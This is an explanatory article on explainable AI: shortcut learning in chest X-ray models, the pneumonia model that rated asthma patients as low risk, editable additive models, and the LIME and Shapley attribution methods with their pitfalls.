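# Explainable AI during and after training, and what explanations of a model's decisions can show

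## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and what it could show

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the set of techniques for finding out how a machine-learning model reached an output, for instance why it classed one chest X-ray as healthy and another as showing pneumonia. MYCIN, a research system of the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, used rules that people had written by hand, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. A neural network instead contains parameters, usually a great many, which are numbers set by a training procedure. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, screened chest X-rays with a network of 6,963,081 parameters, which is small by present standards. Nobody can tell why such a network made a diagnosis just by reading those numbers.

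### How training chooses a pattern

To train a network, engineers collect examples that pair an input with the correct answer, such as X-rays with a diagnosis attached. The network processes a few of them, a formula called the loss measures how far its answers lie from the correct ones, and the training program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many thousands of such steps the errors on the examples are small. The engineers then check the network on held-out examples, which come from the same source but played no part in setting the parameters. In symbols, training searches for a model h with a low value of

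E[ℓ(h(X), Y)],

which is the loss ℓ averaged over inputs X and correct answers Y from that source.

This expression has no term for the grounds for an answer, though the designers want the diagnosis to depend on diseased tissue. The relation between input and output that they want the model to learn is the *intended pattern*. A *feature* is anything a decision can depend on, either a property of the input or a direction in the model's internal state. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't part of the intended pattern. If a shortcut predicts the answer as well as the intended pattern does, the average loss is the same for both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the stronger claim that deep networks always learn the easiest solution available. But which solution is easiest depends on the combination of architecture, data, loss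 and optimisation method, so designers can seldom predict it.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good held-out performance. Their simplest example comes from epidemiology and involves no neural network. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this rate, so they can't identify β and D separately. For example, a β of 1.3 per day with a D of 1 day and a β of 0.35 per day with a D of 20 days both fit the early data, because both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. Under the model's equations,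 however, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 3% in the first case and 58% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

They found the same thing in real data. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Each model used different variants to represent clusters of nearly interchangeable ones. The models did about equally well on the British group that supplied the training data, but their performance varied much more on a "non-British" group. A model's score in one group barely predicted its score in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135).

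Sometimes a shortcut makes the model more accurate on the available data, so training favours it, which is worse than a tie of this kind. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual hospitals.

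To test whether the gap in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers drew new samples. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on its own test images and 0.732 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on its own test images and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because that collection held only 39 cases of pneumonia, but they are clear enough to show that a wider gap made the network worse on X-rays from elsewhere, even though it raised the score on the network's own test images, which engineers would normally check.

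### One thousand X-rays

Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, half of them from ill patients. Every X-ray from an ill patient shows a lesion and also has a sticker, which staff on the patient's ward put there. The X-rays from healthy patients have neither.

| Lesion | Sticker | X-rays in the data | Model that reads the lesion | Model that reads the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 500 | ill | ill |
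| no | no | 500 | healthy | healthy |
| yes | no | 0 | ill | healthy |
| no | yes | 0 | healthy | ill |

Both models are right on all 1,000 X-rays, and they will be right on every further X-ray that follows the same pattern. The rules "ill if there is a lesion and a sticker" and "ill if there is a lesion or a sticker" do equally well. In total, four rules fit, because the data determine the answer in two rows of the table and leave it open in the other two. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes to measure underspecification in much this way, by counting the ways to fit the data that give different predictions on new kinds of input.

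A researcher can separate the rules only with images that have one feature and not the other, and needs both kinds. For an X-ray with a lesion and no sticker, the lesion rule and the "or" rule both give the answer "ill". For a stickered X-ray of a healthy patient, the lesion rule gives "healthy" and the "or" rule gives "ill".

Real X-rays contain many incidental cues that a network can use. The networks that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise a hospital responded to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Another of their networks distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand. *Detecting Shortcuts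 in Medical Images* (2022) examines collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest drain, so an X-ray that shows a drain usually comes from a patient who has already been diagnosed. Some patients have a collapsed lung but no drain yet, so the researchers could exclude the images with drains and still have cases of the condition. When they did, performance fell.

Suppose the missing images become available and the model does depend on the lesion. The explanation "it looked at the lesion" still doesn't identify which feature of the lesion the model uses. If every lesion in the data is both irregular in outline and brighter than the tissue around it, we can't separate the effects of shape and brightness, just as we couldn't separate those of the lesion and the sticker before. A model that depends on brightness will call a harmless bright patch a disease and miss a faint lesion. Real medical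 datasets can contain similar shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

### Kinds of explanation

A *built-in explanation* comes from the model's design or training objective and is part of how the model reaches its decision. A risk score that adds up points for age and blood pressure has one. So does a network that must first estimate *concepts*, meaning properties with human names such as wing colour, and then decide from those estimates alone. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate procedure run on the finished model. The most common kind is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. For an image, researchers draw the scores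 over the pixels as a *heat map*.

Built-in explanations are often safer, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested like any other. Their example is attention, the weights with which a language network combines parts of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this.

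Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Some concern one output and others the whole model, and many explanations of single outputs do not together explain the model. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) point out that attributions identify the features that mattered but not how the model uses them. An attribution for one patient may identify age and blood pressure without showing whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks, which makes a large difference for the next patient. To explain a whole model, they require a checkable hypothesis, with evidence, about every part and every way the parts combine. They do this for PREDICT, a formula New Zealand doctors use to estimate heart-disease risk, but doing the same by hand for a model with seven million parameters is unrealistic.

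The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations causes the most trouble. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computes, and *plausible* if a person finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, although none of the maps would show what the model computed. Better decisions by users therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. People also cannot establish this by judging the explanation themselves, because anyone who could recognise the model's true computation would not need the explanation.

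*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) even calls implausible explanations the really useful ones. The X-ray case supports this, since a heat map centred on the sticker would look absurd to a radiologist but is the one the hospital most needs to see. The same caution applies to a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer, because it can read well regardless of what the model computed.

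For most networks, nobody knows the right explanation to compare with. Experimenters get round this with a *planted fault*, a shortcut or objective they put into a model on purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

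### Four claims in one sentence

Someone says: "The model called this patient ill because of the lesion." The sentence can carry four claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest is *influence*, the claim that this feature affected this output. It requires an *intervention test*, in which a researcher changes only that feature and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The test needs a control, because editing an image makes it slightly unusual, which could change the output by itself. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) included such a control in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Heat maps of their networks often highlighted laterality markers, the labels that show left and right on an X-ray. The researchers swapped these markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images and, as a control, swapped random patches of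 the same size. Swapping the markers changed the output significantly more.

A *process* claim is a claim about how the model computed its output. Researchers investigate such claims using *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network holds at each layer while it processes an input. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations predict refusal, that is a correlation. If altering them causes the model to refuse, they offer a way to control refusal. Neither result shows that these activations are *the* mechanism of refusal, because another route through the network may also produce it. In a pilot study of 50 papers with 186 claims, the researchers judged that about half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, which they attributed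 more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad results.

An explanation also depends on the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares defensible ways of analysing one model on one task. The two most common conclusions were that the behaviour lies in a broad set of components in the early layers (41.1% of analyses) and that it lies in a small set in the late layers (28.5%). Two analyses picked at random disagreed about 73% of the time. A single trace through a network is therefore weak evidence for a claim about the model's process until other reasonable analyses agree with it.

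*Scope* is the claim that the same holds for other inputs. Explanations of all thousand of the hospital's X-rays would not establish it, because they all come from the two filled rows of the table. D'Amour and colleagues describe suitable stress tests: measuring performance within subgroups, measuring performance on data from a different source, and comparing matched inputs that differ in one chosen respect.

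The last claim, *intention*, is that the pattern is the one the designers wanted. It draws on the other three, and it also requires knowing which features belong to the disease, which no examination of the model can show. Merry and colleagues note that an explanation of a model can be complete and valid even when the model is wrong about the world.

### An accurate model with a faithful explanation

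Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no amount of accuracy and faithfulness would close this gap. They are concerned with scientists who train an opaque model, explain it, and present the explanation as a finding about nature. If f is the phenomenon, h the model and g the explanation, then reliability compares the outputs of h with the outcomes of f, and faithfulness compares g with h. Neither comparison includes the structure of f, meaning its causes and mechanisms, so a better score on either is not evidence about that structure. They work through three cases.

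The COVID-19 networks are the easy case. Their positive and negative X-rays came from different sources with different markers, and the networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. The heat maps faithfully showed what the networks relied on, but they displayed the markers the same way as cloudy lungs. Readers needed knowledge of radiology to see that only the lungs were a valid basis for diagnosis.

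Patient positioning is a harder case. DeGrave and colleagues found that it differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. If positioning tracked disease in every population that researchers could test, adding another population would not show whether a model relied on positioning, because such a model would still give the right answers. A sick patient positioned like the healthy ones would show it, but by assumption no such patient can be found. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions all patients the same way, and to do either they would already need to know something about how positioning and disease are related.

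In the last case the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Two such models can still compute the same answers by different internal mechanisms, only one of which resembles nature's. A scientist with that model would hold a true belief about nature's mechanism, but only by luck, because her evidence would be no better than that of a colleague with the other model.

How much this matters depends on what people want from the model. Oh and Jin accept that for prediction alone, tracking the outcomes is enough, and a hospital would welcome a model that was right about every possible patient. The positioning case is the one that should worry a designer, because posture and disease could stop occurring together. The network needs to depend on disease, though it doesn't need to work as a lung does. Oh and Jin also accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the phenomenon,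 provided that theory, experiment or other evidence from outside the model supports it.

One reply is to build the right structure into the model from the start, so that any faithful explanation must include it. Oh and Jin answer that this structure comes from the designers' assumptions, not from anything found in the model. The structure also constrains the model only as far as the designers specify it. A network that must decide through a lesion score cannot substitute posture for the lesion, but it can still compute that score from brightness.

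## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh set out to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. Treating the average pneumonia inpatient cost 18 to 28 times as much as treating the average outpatient, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The group wanted a model that would use what a doctor knows at the first examination to estimate a patient's risk of dying. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics.

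In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients had died. One model was a neural network with about 600 parameters. Another was a set of rules that a program derived from the data. One rule was that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 will survive.

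The records covered only hospital patients. To use them for decisions about home treatment, the researchers had to assume that a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They stated this assumption, as did Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, which describes the rule-learning program. The assumption couldn't be tested on these records. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have tested it, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home.

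### How the asthma rule came to light

Caruana (2017), a member of the project, describes what happened next in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The rule-learning program produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying. When the researchers asked the doctors about it, the doctors said they considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them at once, often to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

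The rule accurately described the patients in the records, but it was dangerous to follow. The designers wanted to predict the risk a patient faces before treatment, but the records showed the risk that remained after it. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the care that was keeping them alive.

The neural network was the most accurate model and a strong candidate for a clinical trial. The researchers assumed that it had also learned the asthma pattern, although nobody demonstrated this. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists several possible repairs, such as deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients. But the group held the network back because it might have learned other patterns of the same kind that the less accurate rules had missed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia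 also received intensive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home. The group instead chose logistic regression, which multiplies each finding by a weight and adds up the results. This model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

Neither of the two 1990s papers includes the asthma rule, so we know how it was discovered only from later recollections. The pattern itself has better support, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in 2015 when they trained a new kind of model on data from the same patients.

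### A sum of curves

The new model is a *generalized additive model*, a type that statisticians developed in the 1980s, with some pairwise terms added. Its formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds, which the researchers call the risk score. The constant β₀ sets the score of an average patient. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points to add or subtract for one feature, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and researchers can draw it as a coloured grid. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

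*Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) outlines the fitting procedure. The program first fits the curves without any pairs of features. It builds them from many small decision trees, each of which uses one feature and corrects part of the error left by the earlier trees. It then freezes the curves and searches the remaining error for pairs of features that matter jointly. The 46 pneumonia features form 1,035 pairs, and the final model contains ten. The researchers chose that number by testing on held-back parts of the training data. Finally, the program shifts every term so that its average over the training patients is zero. The researchers repeated the process on 100 random resamples of the data, which gave them a rough band of uncertainty around each curve. Later versions are called *explainable boosting machines*.

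Age and cancer show why the pairs are useful. The risk of dying from pneumonia rises with age among patients without cancer, but among cancer patients the youngest have the highest risk, probably because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. A model that only adds one age curve and one cancer term cannot represent both trends.

Caruana and colleagues compared the additive models with opaque ones on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which of a hospital's patients would return within 30 days. The scores are AUCs on test patients.

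| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs performs at least as well as both opaque models. *GAM Changer* (2021) reports similar scores on the pneumonia data: 0.853 for an additive model and 0.850 and 0.845 for two opaque ones. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the old network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients, roughly the same as the additive model. Most of the additive model's gain over logistic regression seems to come from its finer curves. The logistic regression used age ranges and other intervals chosen by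 doctors, and when the additive model used the same intervals, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Reading one patient's score

Because the score is a sum, a doctor can account for a single prediction term by term. One patient in the readmission data had a predicted chance of returning of 93.26%. The average rate was 8.91%, which corresponds to a score of −2.32, and every patient's sum starts there. The six largest terms for this patient were:

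- 40 inpatient visits in total: +0.314
- 19 inpatient visits in the last 12 months: +0.302
- 10 in the last 6 months: +0.278
- 4 in the last 3 months: +0.214
- large doses of amoxicillin, an antibiotic: +0.199
- large doses of verapamil, a drug for high blood pressure and angina: +0.187

The top six terms together add 1.49 points and bring the score to −0.83, a probability of about 30%. A probability of 93.26% corresponds to a score of +2.63, so the model's other 4,450 terms must add the remaining 3.46 points. A doctor who reads only the top six sees less than a third of what raised this patient's score above the average. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain the prediction.

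The first four terms also overlap, since a visit last month counts in all of them. The model could have given more points to one of these counts and fewer to another with little effect on its predictions. The overlap hardly matters for this patient, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change the model.

### Editing a curve

A doctor can repair the pneumonia model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. The other terms stay the same, and because each term averages zero, removing one doesn't change the average score. The age curve also needed repair because it fell after age 100, where the data included very few patients. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana repairs it by requiring that the curve never fall.

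Editing a term removes only the effect that term contains. Suppose every asthma patient in the training data wheezes, nobody else does, and good care lowers these patients' scores by 0.6. Then any asthma and wheezing terms that add up to −0.6 fit the data equally well.

| Asthma term | Wheezing term | Sum before the edit | Sum after setting the asthma term to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
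| −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| +0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

The edit works only in the first row. In the last row, the asthma term has the sign doctors expect, so they would probably approve the model unedited, even though it still rates asthma patients as low risk. Real features seldom coincide so exactly, but the 46 features in the pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and both can carry part of the signal.

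Deleting the asthma feature before training also produces the result in the third row. The model learns the same pattern from wheezing, where nobody will look for it. Caruana therefore insists on keeping suspect features during training and correcting their effects afterwards. He also warns that part of a feature's curve can move into a pairwise term without changing any prediction, so an apparent repair may only have moved the fault.

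Anyone who edits the model must still decide how high to set the new asthma term. The records contain no asthma patients who stayed at home, so the value has to come from medical judgement. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a missing feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining, after which the asthma term would probably show a raised risk. A record of the care each patient received would be a natural candidate, but it would help only if care varied enough among the asthma patients in the data, and hospitals had good reason not to vary it.

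### Rudin's argument for readable models

The pneumonia group gave up some accuracy to have a model it could read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, defended this kind of choice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model on every input would be an equivalent model, and people could use it in place of the original. Any simpler explanation is wrong for some inputs, and users can't easily tell which. She also argues that, for tables of meaningful features, opaque models usually lack the large advantage in accuracy that might justify accepting these errors. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A few rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict about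 as well. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. Swamy, Frej and Käser also reject post-hoc explanations as the way forward in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Is Not Post-Hoc Explanations* (2025).

When many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple, so Rudin expects a readable model to exist. The statistician Leo Breiman called having many such models the *Rashomon effect*, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It is much the same as underspecification. In the pneumonia project, the error rates of the eight models were within one percentage point of each other, though the models used anywhere from 6 to 46 findings. The researchers estimated that telling two of them apart statistically would have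 taken 450,665 patients on average. One of the eight had only ten parameters, few enough for a doctor to work through on paper.

On another of the project's datasets, logistic regression was less accurate than the neural network, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.86. Cooper and colleagues concluded in 2005 that because pneumonia is so common, even small improvements in prediction would probably bring significant benefits, and that researchers should therefore seek the most accurate model possible. Rudin could answer that a better readable model would have closed the gap, as the additive model did on the first dataset. Caruana and colleagues report no additive model for the second dataset, so this remains untested.

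Additive models are harder to interpret when the data are images or text. A doctor can make sense of a curve for age but not of one for the brightness of a single pixel, since a lesion can appear anywhere in an X-ray. Caruana concedes that additive models are readable only if their features are, and that they do worse than deep networks on pixels and speech. Rudin's argument applies to images and text only if a network can first turn the pixels or words into readable features, which some image and language models are now designed to do.

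The Rashomon effect is also a reason not to read too much into any one model. One of the eight pneumonia models didn't use age at all, and someone who read only that model might conclude that age has no bearing on survival. The choice of model also matters for patients. Cooper and colleagues set five of the models so that each predicted survival for 60% of the test patients. At least one model predicted survival for 144 patients who died, but all five did so for only 33 of them. For the other 111, the prediction would depend on which model a hospital used.

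### Misreading a readable model

*Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) examines air pollution and asthma attacks in children in coastal Virginia. A linear model made sulphur dioxide, which irritates the airways, look protective. The researchers also fitted sparse models, which keep only a few terms but allow pairs. In these, the relative risk for sulphur dioxide was 10% higher, and the protective effect disappeared. The sparse models showed the gas doing more harm in combination with nitrogen dioxide or high temperatures, which the researchers think could explain part of the difference. Both kinds of model are readable, but anyone who took the linear one as a finding about children's lungs would have been misled. The sparse models were also less accurate than a neural network, so on this dataset too, readability meant giving up some accuracy.

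A term's sign can therefore depend on which other terms the model contains. A feature unrelated to the outcome can even receive weight if it helps cancel noise in another feature. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves as causal and show how the data can mislead. The pneumonia data contain no heart rates from 40 to 120 beats per minute, because the database stored a zero both for a normal rate and for one missing from the patient's medical record. The model's heart-rate curve is flat over this range, which could be misread as showing that differences within it have no effect. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, lowers the predicted risk of patients whose level nobody measured, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well.

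### The four claims

The claim of influence needs no separate experiment for the asthma term, because changing the entry from "yes" to "no" changes the score by exactly the amount given by that term and any pairs containing asthma. The process claim also holds, since the sum is the whole computation, although the division between curves and pairs is partly a convention of the fitting program. The formula applies to every patient, including those with a heart rate of 80. But it describes only the model's output, which no data support for patients with that heart rate or for asthma patients treated at home.

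The curve doesn't show whether the pattern suits the model's purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the asthma term, while a hospital deciding whom to admit must change it. The doctors could judge the pattern because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. The model also assigns lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation before anyone edits those terms.

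## Huskies mistaken for wolves, explained with LIME and Shapley values

Additive models don't suit photographs, so image classifiers need another kind of explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a post-hoc method for explaining any classifier, including image networks. LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it never uses the model's parameters. It changes the input many times and records how the output changes.

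### The 2016 experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model they had deliberately made faulty. They hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression on these photographs, using activations from Inception, a Google image network, as features. On 60 more photographs, the model output "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

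The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs and no explanations. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about two, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of the image that contributed to each output, and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

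| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

LIME highlighted the cue that the classifier used, and nearly all the students recognised it. It is less certain how much of the change came from the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. Also, no comparison group answered twice without explanations, so a second look at the photographs may explain some of the gain. Both mistakes involved snow, which is probably why 12 students suspected it from the start. Snow is also easy to see and name, unlike, for example, a difference in sharpness between images from two scanners. Later researchers ran tests with users who didn't know what fault to look for.

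The same paper has better evidence from a fault that nobody planted. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity, with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that some outputs depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. A second version, trained without many such words, did worse on newsgroup messages (88.6%) but better on web pages (69.0%). People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, were good at picking the better version from the explanations. Others crossed out words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Each final classifier took three rounds of this by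 successive participants, about 11 minutes in total, and did much better on web pages.

### How LIME works

LIME explains one output at a time. For the photograph of a husky in snow, a program takes these steps:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
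4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the patches present in each copy, using at most K patches.

Let x be the original photograph, z an altered copy, and z′ the list of ones and zeros that records which patches the copy keeps. The program looks for patch weights w that minimise

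Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here f(z) is the classifier's output and D measures distance. The *kernel width* σ sets how quickly a copy loses weight with distance from the original. The program selects at most K patches with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. If greying out the snow usually lowers the probability of "wolf", the snow gets a positive weight.

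Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that judged each product review from at most ten words. These models were simple enough for the researchers to know which words they used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. That is good evidence for LIME on models of this kind, but people mostly want to use it on far more complicated ones.

### Settings that change the answer

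The first setting is what replaces a missing patch. The husky classifier responded to any light background at the bottom of the picture, so if the program had painted patches white instead of grey, the output would probably have stayed at "wolf" and the snow would have received little weight. The choice of patches also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain because the colour covers the whole image.

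The kernel width can even reverse an explanation. Suppose a model gives patients these risk scores according to body temperature, and a doctor wants an explanation for a patient at 38 °C:

| Temperature (°C) | 35 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A line fitted to the predictions from 37 to 39 degrees rises by 1 point per degree. A line fitted to all seven predictions, with equal weights, falls by about 0.14 points per degree. The first line suggests that fever raises this patient's risk, while the second suggests that fever slightly lowers it. Both are correct fits to the same model, and they differ only in how wide a temperature range around the patient they cover. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter in a seminar book from LMU Munich, calls the definition of the neighbourhood arbitrary when the analyst has no prior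 information.

Other choices have smaller but similar effects. Gruber's *LIME and Sampling* explains that two runs on the same input can produce quite different weights because the altered copies are random. Changing a feature's units can change its distances, and so the result. R Project documentation describes a variant with a different distance measure that needs no kernel width, while *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, by Porcari, Breschi and Formentin, proposes a program that tunes the width automatically. Either would stop an analyst from picking the width that gives the most agreeable explanation. At a minimum, a LIME explanation should come with its settings and a measure of how well the linear model fits the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this measure to users.

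### Shapley values

Removing one feature at a time is a simpler way to explain an output, but it fails for the rule "ill if there is a lesion or a sticker". When an X-ray has both, removing either one leaves the output at "ill", so neither seems to matter. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem when they tested a method of this kind on decision trees.

Lloyd Shapley's work in game theory offers a way round it. In 1953 he proposed dividing the proceeds of a joint effort by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to features and called the result SHAP. Let v(T) be the model's output when it has only the features in the set T. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

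φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to T, and the first is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in T come before i. With two features there are only two orderings, so

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

We can compare an X-ray that has a lesion and a sticker with one that has neither, counting "ill" as 1 and "healthy" as 0. Under the "or" rule, whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature gets ½ on average over the two orders. Under the rule "ill if there is a lesion and a sticker", the first feature adds nothing and the second raises the output to 1, so each again gets ½. The attributions are the same, but removing the sticker changes the output from "ill" to "healthy" only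 under the second rule.

### What to put in place of a missing feature

Lundberg and Lee showed that only one attribution in the class they studied has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output. But a network can't run on part of an input, so someone has to choose a definition of v(T), and several are reasonable. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that these definitions give very different results, which in their view makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

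Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. To explain the output at x₁ = x₂ = 1, we can fill in an absent feature *independently*, drawing from all its values in the data, or *conditionally*, drawing only from cases that match the features we already have.

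| | Drawn independently | Drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| v with x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| v with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Attribution to x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

The columns differ when only x₂ is present. An independent draw of x₁ gives 0 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. In a conditional draw, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the output is 1. The conditional draw therefore gives x₂ an attribution of ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, although the model does not use x₂.

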